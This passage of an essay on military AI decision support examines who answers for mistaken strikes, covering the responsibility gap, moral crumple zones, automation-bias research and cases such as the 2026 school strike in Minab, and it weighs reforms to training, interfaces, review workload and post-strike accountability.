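4. So some strikes kill people by mistake and leave nobody whom it would be fair to blame.
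5. Somebody ought to answer for such deaths.

If all of this is true, an armed force must either blame the approver unfairly or leave the deaths unanswered.

The claim about battlefield conditions is plausible, but it covers fewer cases than it may seem to. The major could not have known about the frames the software had left out. The crew who attacked the hospital in Kunduz, however, watched it for 68 minutes and had doubts about it. The mistake was hard for them to notice, but they had some chance of doing so.

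Almost everyone accepts that it is unfair to blame people for errors they could not avoid, unless their own earlier choices made those errors unavoidable. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still to blame, because they chose to drive. Similarly, an approver who skipped the training or switched off the warnings cannot later plead ignorance. The exception does not apply to a major who followed orders to take the night shift and use the software as installed.

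Much of the dispute is about whether only the person who gave approval is answerable, when other people chose the software, set the filter's threshold and decided how many targets each officer would review. It also depends on what "answering" for a death means. If it means accepting personal blame, there may be nobody to blame for an honest and unavoidable mistake. If it means explaining publicly what happened, compensating the family and correcting the cause, a state can do this without finding a guilty person.

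### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its best-known name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does because they assume one of the two controls it. Matthias argued that this assumption fails for machines that learn, because their behaviour depends on experience that neither the maker nor the user can fully predict, and that nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame.

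In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. He argued that the programmers are not at fault if they gave fair warning of the weapon's limits, that the commander cannot fairly be blamed for choices outside their control, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. Since Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

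Decision support seems to escape this conclusion because a person decides, but there can still be an accountability gap if that person had no means of judging the advice. The gap would be narrower than Sparrow's and vary from case to case. There might be one if the major had only the label and ninety seconds, but not if he or she had a drone overhead and ten minutes to use it.

Matthias also relies too heavily on unpredictability. Developers who have tested their model properly can predict roughly how many trucks in a thousand it will mislabel, even if they cannot predict that it will mistake a particular truck for a launcher. Similarly, someone who keeps a dangerous dog in an unfenced garden is to blame if it bites, although they could not have known whom it would bite. A learning machine creates a true responsibility gap only if its errors were unforeseeable even in general, or if nobody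 could reasonably have been expected to test for them.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was concerned with the opposite danger, that the wrong person would be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

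One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a control-room light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation. They had mistaken information about the state of the machine for a fact about the world, much as the major did with "85%".

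An approver can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Their name is on the decision, they acted last, and under the framework, the strike counts as controlled by human judgement. Investigators will quickly find the person "in the loop", but may need months to work out who set the threshold.

Elish described how people tend to assign blame, but did not claim that every operator is innocent. An approver who ignored a clear warning deserves blame even if others deserve more. People can also shift blame from themselves to the machine. Officers who rushed a decision may find it convenient to call the result an AI error, particularly if no outsider can examine the software.

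### What commanders choose

One way out of the dilemma is to hold commanders responsible for the conditions in which approvers work. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, a commander who cut the review time enough to turn careful reviewers into hurried ones could expect about 60 more mistaken strikes. Each reviewer might truthfully say that a particular mistake was impossible to catch in the time available, but the commander who set that time could not use this excuse.

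A commander can be blamed for hurrying reviewers only if the commander knew, or could have found out, how many more errors they would miss as a result. If an armed force never measures how many errors its reviewers catch, its commanders have an excuse, and responsibility moves to whoever decided not to measure. There may also be a good military reason for the hurry, such as launchers that will fire on a city by morning. The commander would then have to justify trading accuracy for speed, but would not necessarily be to blame for doing so.

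Criminal law deals poorly with such choices. Expecting some of 1,000 strikes to be mistakes, without knowing which, is different from intending to attack civilians, and every commander in a large war can expect some mistakes. Professional consequences, such as a reprimand or the loss of a command, are more likely. These provide some accountability, but the superiors who decide whether to impose them may have wanted the speed themselves.

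### Organisations and compensation

States and companies can answer for a mistake without proof of what a particular officer was thinking. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody committed a crime. The same reasoning would cover strikes that software recommended.

In practice, victims of war have few ways of obtaining such payments. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system on the *Vincennes*. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims because US law bars suits over combat in wartime, and the judges extended this protection to the manufacturers. Relatives were eventually compensated through diplomacy, after the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million, without admitting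 legal liability, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

Compensation is a way of answering for the harm that helps the family and does not require a scapegoat. However, a defence ministry can treat it as a running cost and change nothing, and the family learns little from it about why the strike happened.

### Records of the decision

Software can make a decision easier to explain afterwards, because it can record what each user saw and did. Without Aegis's recordings, the *Vincennes* inquiry would have had to rely much more on the crew's mistaken memories.

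An article in The Cove proposes that units keep a record of each strike based on an AI recommendation, including the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. Before the strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one by name. Investigators could then establish what the commander knew. The article illustrates the need for such records with the dispute over Israel's Lavender targeting system. Either the Israeli procedures were inadequate, as *+972 Magazine*'s reporting suggests, or they were adequate but too poorly documented to withstand independent review.

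A record of the approver's actions alone could worsen the "moral crumple zone", in which the approver takes the blame for failures elsewhere in the system. It would show, for example, that a major approved a strike at 02:47 after opening one image, but little about why. A fair record would also include the threshold someone else set, the data the filter discarded, the number of cases waiting, and any order to hurry. Even that record would be useless unless someone with authority over the commanders read it.

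### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Most of the pupils were girls aged 7 to 12. Just Security describes three Tomahawk cruise missiles striking in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

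Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's July investigation for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In late November, O'Connor gave a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. On the Iranian figures, the strike was the US military's deadliest incident for civilians since it bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991, as Stewart and Ali (2026) noted in their Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

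The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The school had a website. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which directs the war, reportedly used this label to produce target coordinates without checking it against current imagery. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible.

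The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report on what investigators found, says that an analyst had flagged the change years earlier, in a 2019 note that nobody saw, and that the relevant computer systems did not communicate with each other.

CNN's sources said that senior commanders also received more general warnings from databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes out of what two of the sources called "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN about the messages to senior officials. All three are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published anything that confirms or refutes their account.

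### What part the software played

Early reports mostly attributed the strike on a school in Iran to human error rather than AI. In the *New York Times* article *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in the Oman Observer, officials said that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was probably a common human one. In Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign thought the base had come from a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets.

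Later reports were less favourable. O'Connor writes that press accounts citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. The software at issue is Palantir's Maven, which at the time included Anthropic's language model Claude. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), the company's chief technology officer denies that AI picks targets at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

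These accounts can be reconciled. People applied the wrong label before the war and failed to correct it, so the software probably did not create the error. Officers could still have relied on the software too much if they assumed that an old label on a modern screen had been checked recently. Just Security raises this possibility, writing that AI may have "laundered" the mistake into the strike plan with a false air of confidence. Without the military's findings or the system's records, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

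More software might have saved the school, because a program that compared old and new satellite images could have picked out the fence and the new entrances. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers normally check targets in the last day or two before a strike and request this kind of comparison if they see an anomaly. So they use the tool best suited to finding anomalies only after they have noticed one themselves. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for the school.

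Sankar's figures also bear on who could have caught the mistake. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If the 50 planners worked ten eight-hour days, each strike received four person-hours of work. One person planning all 1,000 in four hours spends about 14 seconds on each. Sankar may have meant only the matching of weapons to targets that others had already vetted, but even then 49 fewer people would be looking at the list.

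### Who could have known and who could have stopped it

| Who | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | That the site had changed | Flagged it, which the analyst reportedly did |
| The DIA | The same, if the note had reached the people who kept the label | Corrected the label |
| Central Command's targeting staff | That the building was a school, from current imagery or an internet search | Checked before drawing up coordinates |
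| Legal advisers | Probably only what the target file contained | Asked when somebody had last verified it |
| Senior commanders | That much of the target data was out of date, if CNN's sources are right | Held back targets until someone had rechecked them |
| The missile crews | Probably only the coordinates | Very little |

Battlefield conditions do not explain this mistake well. The school was at a fixed site and had been a school for about a decade. The American planners chose the day the war began, so they were partly responsible for any shortage of time on their side. They may have had good reasons to attack many sites at once, before Iran could disperse its forces, but those were reasons to recheck the target list earlier or leave the doubtful entries for the second day.

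Some people may still have had no real chance of catching the error. A lawyer who received a file marked "naval base" would have had little reason to suspect a school, and according to Just Security, a legal review based on the old label would have missed the problem. The dilemma's claim about unavoidable errors may therefore hold for the lawyer and the missile crews but not for Central Command as a whole. Blaming the person who gave the last approval for this one building would be fair only if that person knew about the warnings or had time to check.

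The reported warnings make the senior commanders' position much worse, but a war crime would still be hard to prove. A commander can know that many entries are old without knowing that one of them is a school. Just Security's conclusion that the known facts fall well short of showing intent probably still holds. A charge of recklessness, where the law allows it, or of dereliction of duty would be easier to support, because a commander who received such a warning knew what needed checking. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case.

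Other people could have reduced the risk long before the war. Wes Bryant advised the Pentagon on precision targeting and civilian harm at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence until 2025, when the Trump administration moved to close the centre and cut staff who did this work. He told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" and that using outdated imagery had been common. Because that habit existed before the cuts, it is harder to blame the cuts alone. No published evidence shows that the missing staff would have reviewed this target, but they would have been the people most likely to object when commanders set the warnings aside.

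There may have been a last chance to stop the strike after the first missile hit, since anyone watching the site might have seen that something was wrong before the second and third arrived. If the launch plan was fixed in advance and nobody was watching, whoever approved the plan had given up that chance.

### Who has answered

Nobody has publicly answered for the strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried it out. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. According to CNN, the report was still with Central Command in July, and the command had restricted the interviews to a few officers. The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November, almost nine months after the strike.

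Some of the people involved have therefore had to explain themselves to an investigator. But their explanations went to the command whose decisions were under examination, so the process holds that command's leaders only weakly accountable. Congress could impose consequences on those leaders, and more than two dozen senators asked in July for an unclassified account. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing.

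As of early July, the military had also not ordered a detailed third stage of damage assessment for Minab. Analysts, usually from the DIA, almost always carry one out after a noteworthy strike. One of CNN's sources said the leadership was in "damage control". A year before, the DIA's assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted the president, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official gave CNN a different explanation, that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the causes went back years. Both explanations could be true, but the official's would be more convincing if the investigation had since produced a public result.

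President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that there could be "a conclusive report". It may be difficult to find out which officer ignored which warning, but the state can accept responsibility without knowing this because it is responsible for all its forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Four months later, the administration had not directly accepted the blame.

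Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for both reform and accountability. Reform and accountability are connected, because commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from the interviews that Central Command withheld. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

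The United States has disciplined people for comparable mistakes. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, partly because of outdated maps. The following year, the agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges.

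### The Kabul strike of 2021

No one lost a job or a rank over the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack. Its analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that the driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

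The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake 19 days later, after a *New York Times* investigation had identified Ahmadi. In November Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported that his review had found no violation of the law. He called the strike an honest mistake and attributed it to errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The footage had shown a child two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice. In December the defence secretary accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

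No AI system is known to have recommended the Kabul strike, so mistakes can go unpunished even without AI involvement. Those who carried out the strike also had a better excuse than those who prepared the target list for Iran, because they feared an attack within hours and were watching a moving car. Yet the public learned more about Kabul in ten weeks than it has about Minab in nine months.

The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, attributed the Kabul strike to a breakdown in process, not to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. That may have been fair to the people watching the video. But officers had designed the process, trained people to use it and decided it was good enough for lethal strikes. The review held none of them responsible for its failure.

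## Measures to protect human judgement

Reformers have proposed changes to how officers train, what they see on screen, how headquarters organise reviews, when people make the important decisions, and what commanders may use AI for. The reason is that punishing someone for the Kabul strike would not have given the next crew clearer video or more time. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on soldiers using AI in targeting, so most of the evidence comes from aviation, recruitment and laboratory tasks.

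### Training and warnings

Training is the cheapest of these measures, and governments rely on it most. They hope that an officer who expects errors will look for them.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of warning on people choosing job applicants with the help of an imperfect AI system. Some read that the system could make errors, others read that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group received only general information. Participants who had read about the errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but those who had read about their responsibility did not. This is a problem for responsible-AI frameworks, which emphasise that personnel remain responsible but include little about how a particular system fails. People who checked more also chose better applicants, although this may be because careful people tend to do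 both.

Earlier flight simulator experiments gave mixed results. In studies that Kupfer and colleagues review, participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than those who only saw prompts to verify it.

These benefits did not appear in studies of professionals. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors, although pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, regardless of what the researchers had told them. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues found that neither explicit training about automation bias nor prompts on the display made a difference for professional crews. The samples were small enough to miss a modest benefit, but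 the results may still apply to officers who approve strikes, since they are also professionals with established habits.

Experiencing an automated aid's failures may work better than hearing about them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated technical system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more often afterwards, though they were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. The West Point cadets also resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but that comparison could not show whether training was the cause.

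Such trials measure behaviour soon after the training, but an officer may then see the software be right for months. To keep screeners in practice, airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. A targeting staff could plant false recommendations in the same way. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, adding 50 planted errors would raise the share of wrong ones from 5% to almost 10%, for about 5% more work. Commanders would also learn how many errors their reviewers catch. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, and the software would have to stop them from reaching a launcher.

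### Explanations and uncertainty on the screen

Another approach is to show approvers how the software reached its recommendation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use explanations better if they can choose when to see them, on the theory that someone who asks for an explanation will read it properly.

In two experiments, the first with 73 students and the second with 88, participants decided which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection, and allow for conditions such as rain. Software recommended a vehicle and was wrong on 20% of missions. A sparse display showed how heavily the software weighted each factor. A fuller display also showed how it had calculated the scores, so an attentive user could notice a condition it had missed or miscalculated.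 Participants had at most 24 seconds to decide in the first experiment and 30 in the second.

When they could choose, participants asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it took no extra time to load. About a fifth of them never asked for it. In the first experiment they asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate when they had this choice than when they were given either display.

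The effect of explanations in general matters more for targeting. Tatasciore and colleagues combined six experiments with this task and found that the fuller display helped people accept correct advice, sped up their correct decisions and increased their trust. It did not help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the software. Help with accepting correct advice is useful when choosing a vehicle, but the role of a person approving a target is to catch mistakes.

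The participants were novices, and experts might use explanations differently. But the fuller display contained the clues needed to detect the software's errors, and many explanations would omit them. An explanation of why the software labelled the farm truck as it did might highlight the long chassis but omit the frames in which the tarpaulin hid the truck's shape. The major would learn more from a display of what the software had left out.

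Showing a model's uncertainty has a similar limitation. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported in 2020 that seeing a model's confidence in each prediction helped people trust it more appropriately, but did not make their decisions more accurate. They suggested that, to improve decisions, people also need knowledge the model lacks. A major who reads "60 of 100 labels like this one were right" knows the label is doubtful, but still needs a drone to find out what is under the tarpaulin.

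An interface can also require officers to do some work before they can approve a case. The major might have to open the lowest-scoring frame and attach a second source. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs which made people think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, people liked these designs least, and an officer with forty cases waiting may soon learn to type "confirmed" without checking anything. Requiring the source itself, which an auditor could later open, would make that harder. A related measure is to have officers record a judgement before they see the advice, though people often abandon that judgement afterwards.

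### Independent checks, workload and rest

Adding a colleague does not necessarily reduce automation bias. In one of the flight simulator studies that Kupfer and colleagues review, crews were as prone to it as people working alone. A verification team needs its own sources of information and should preferably report to a superior who is not waiting for the strike.

Intelligence agencies can already vet targets for the US military, but this step is optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command requested it before the strikes on Iran. The Pentagon could make vetting compulsory for any target whose imagery is older than a set limit. The images of the school in Minab were reportedly seven years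 old.

Compulsory vetting would need more people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the posts.

Capping the number of targets each reviewer handles in a day would protect the time available to review each one. GZERO Media (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson as saying that large language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If a proper review takes an hour and a reviewer works eight hours a day, 1,000 targets need 125 reviewers and 5,000 need 625. A commander with only 125 reviewers would have to strike fewer targets or openly suspend the cap. Suspending it might be right during a missile attack, but there would then be a record of who chose speed over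 accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested such a cap in targeting, and the right number would vary with the type of target.

Limits on working hours are more familiar. American rules limit most airline pilots' duty periods to between 9 and 14 hours, depending on when they start and how many flights they make. The US Navy adopted a fatigue policy after two destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that ships followed the policy inconsistently and that few officers slept enough, partly because crews were too small. Small targeting cells would also find it hard to follow such limits with so few people.

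### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike on the school, which officers had reportedly targeted using an out-of-date label. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of September 2026, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more open-source information about civilian activity, and the command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

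Whether the AI check is independent depends mainly on the sources it uses. If Maven checks the target against the military's own database, it will return the same old label. A current satellite image or the school's website does not depend on that label, so checking the target against these sources would be better than having another officer read the same file.

The check is less independent in other respects, because the same platform now presents a target and checks it. A fault in how Maven matches buildings to records could therefore affect both steps. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. According to The Decoder, the main one dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years late. Unless a person corrects a wrong label in the database, the next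 planner may encounter it too.

A flag also works only if somebody acts on it, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before Minab. False alarms make bypassing more likely. If 10 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong, and the check flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones, officers will receive 108 flags, of which only 9 are correct. With eleven false alarms for every real one, officers may start to dismiss every flag. They may also stop examining the 892 targets without a flag, one of which is wrong.

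Central Command could require someone outside the planning staff to resolve each flag before a strike, and have people examine a random sample of the other targets. On these figures, the first rule alone would require 108 investigations. Public accounts of the changes omit the number of errors the new checks catch, so it is too early to call the changes a success.

### Learning from strikes that go wrong

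Armed forces can improve their checks only if they find out which ones failed. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

During the 2019 US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the three men inside as farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim, then opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR. Seven years after the strike, it has not released the results. If the men were labourers, the software correctly detected a vehicle and people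 wrongly treated it as a threat, so a developer who looked only at the detection would count it as a success.

Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon lacks a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would give investigators time to find a fault before it killed more people, much as aviation authorities can ground a type of aircraft after a crash. The pause need not stop a whole campaign. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on sites whose target files were old while still attacking launchers visible on drone video. A wider pause would give the enemy time to fire, and an enemy who knew the rule might try to trigger it with false reports.

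### Deciding before the pressure starts

Commanders can also make some of the hardest choices before they are under time pressure. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would agree in advance, with expert advice, what a system may do and under what conditions.

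Commanders would have to use trials, exercises and simulations to learn how the system behaves before using it in operations. A simulation could slow down a fast system so that people could follow each decision, or speed up a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. If something went wrong later, investigators could compare the system's actions with what commanders had authorised.

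Devitt wrote about autonomous weapons, but a similar directive could bind people who use decision support. It might forbid the major to strike a covered vehicle on the software's label alone, and require the major to look again at any house within 200 metres. The major would then need less courage to refuse a strike, because refusing would mean following an order.

The medical model has known weaknesses. Fagerlin and Schneider argued in *Enough* (2004) that living wills often fail, partly because people cannot predict what they will want in circumstances they have not experienced. Patients also sign for themselves, but the family at the farm has not agreed to anything. The ICRC wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and switch them off in time, which a directive written weeks earlier would not guarantee.

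In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues that last-minute human intervention is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one. They may kill civilians if they attack too readily, or miss an attacker if they hold back. Santoro thinks senior people should decide beforehand how to balance these errors and build that balance into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing, instead of serving as the last check on each target.

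Early decisions cannot anticipate every circumstance of a strike. Santoro replies that if a case is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a single operator under pressure is unlikely to do better. That would be convincing if somebody had to guess, but a person who finds a scene strange can wait, while a model may give an unfamiliar object a high score. Santoro also assumes that the operator has no more information than the system, yet the major might have a patrol's report about the displaced family. And an operator who watches only for patterns would notice a series of attacks on farms only after several had happened.

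Armed forces can keep much of what is useful in both proposals by setting the minimum evidence for approval early, in a directive. The approver could always demand more evidence, but would need a superior's permission to accept less. Some real launchers would escape while the approver waited for that permission.

### Restricting use and the cost of going without

Commanders can also decide in advance not to use a system for certain tasks. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that armed forces set deployment criteria for each context. Relevant questions include how narrow the system's task is, whether its data suit the operation, and whether its users can judge the output. A commander might allow software to find launchers in a desert where it has been tested, but not to rank suspects in an unfamiliar city. But conditions in a new war seldom match the test data, so strict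 criteria could exclude a system when commanders most want it.

Some restrictions apply regardless of context. Keating mentions a 2024 joint statement by the United States and China that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Decision support would comply with that statement even if the leader deciding whether to launch knew only what the software reported. The ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, but that ban would not cover a program that recommends people to an officer as targets.

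There is a good case for a narrower rule that nobody may attack a person merely because software has put them on a list, since most of the men flagged in the earlier example of 10,000 were not fighters. The rule would still allow software to suggest whom to investigate.

Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues make the opposing case in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023). They argue that the debate has focused too much on autonomous weapons and the risks of machines, although AI could support every step of military decision-making and people have weaknesses too. On this view, a force that rejects a useful tool bears some responsibility for the mistakes the tool would have prevented. The mistakes at the hospital in Kunduz and the school in Minab both support this argument, since software might have caught them.

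But the argument depends on the tools reducing harm. The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi found that civilian harm there increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia that year, so the timing does not prove that Maven caused the increase. Still, the case does not support the claim that faster and better detection alone protects civilians.

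The case for using AI is strongest where the software's mistakes do the least damage. If a program wrongly warns that a house is occupied, the major loses ten minutes and perhaps a launcher, but if it mislabels a truck, the major may kill a family. Armed forces could therefore introduce software that warns about civilians sooner than software that nominates targets, and test the targeting software more strictly. They would first have to order the warning software, because according to Lewis, militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them."
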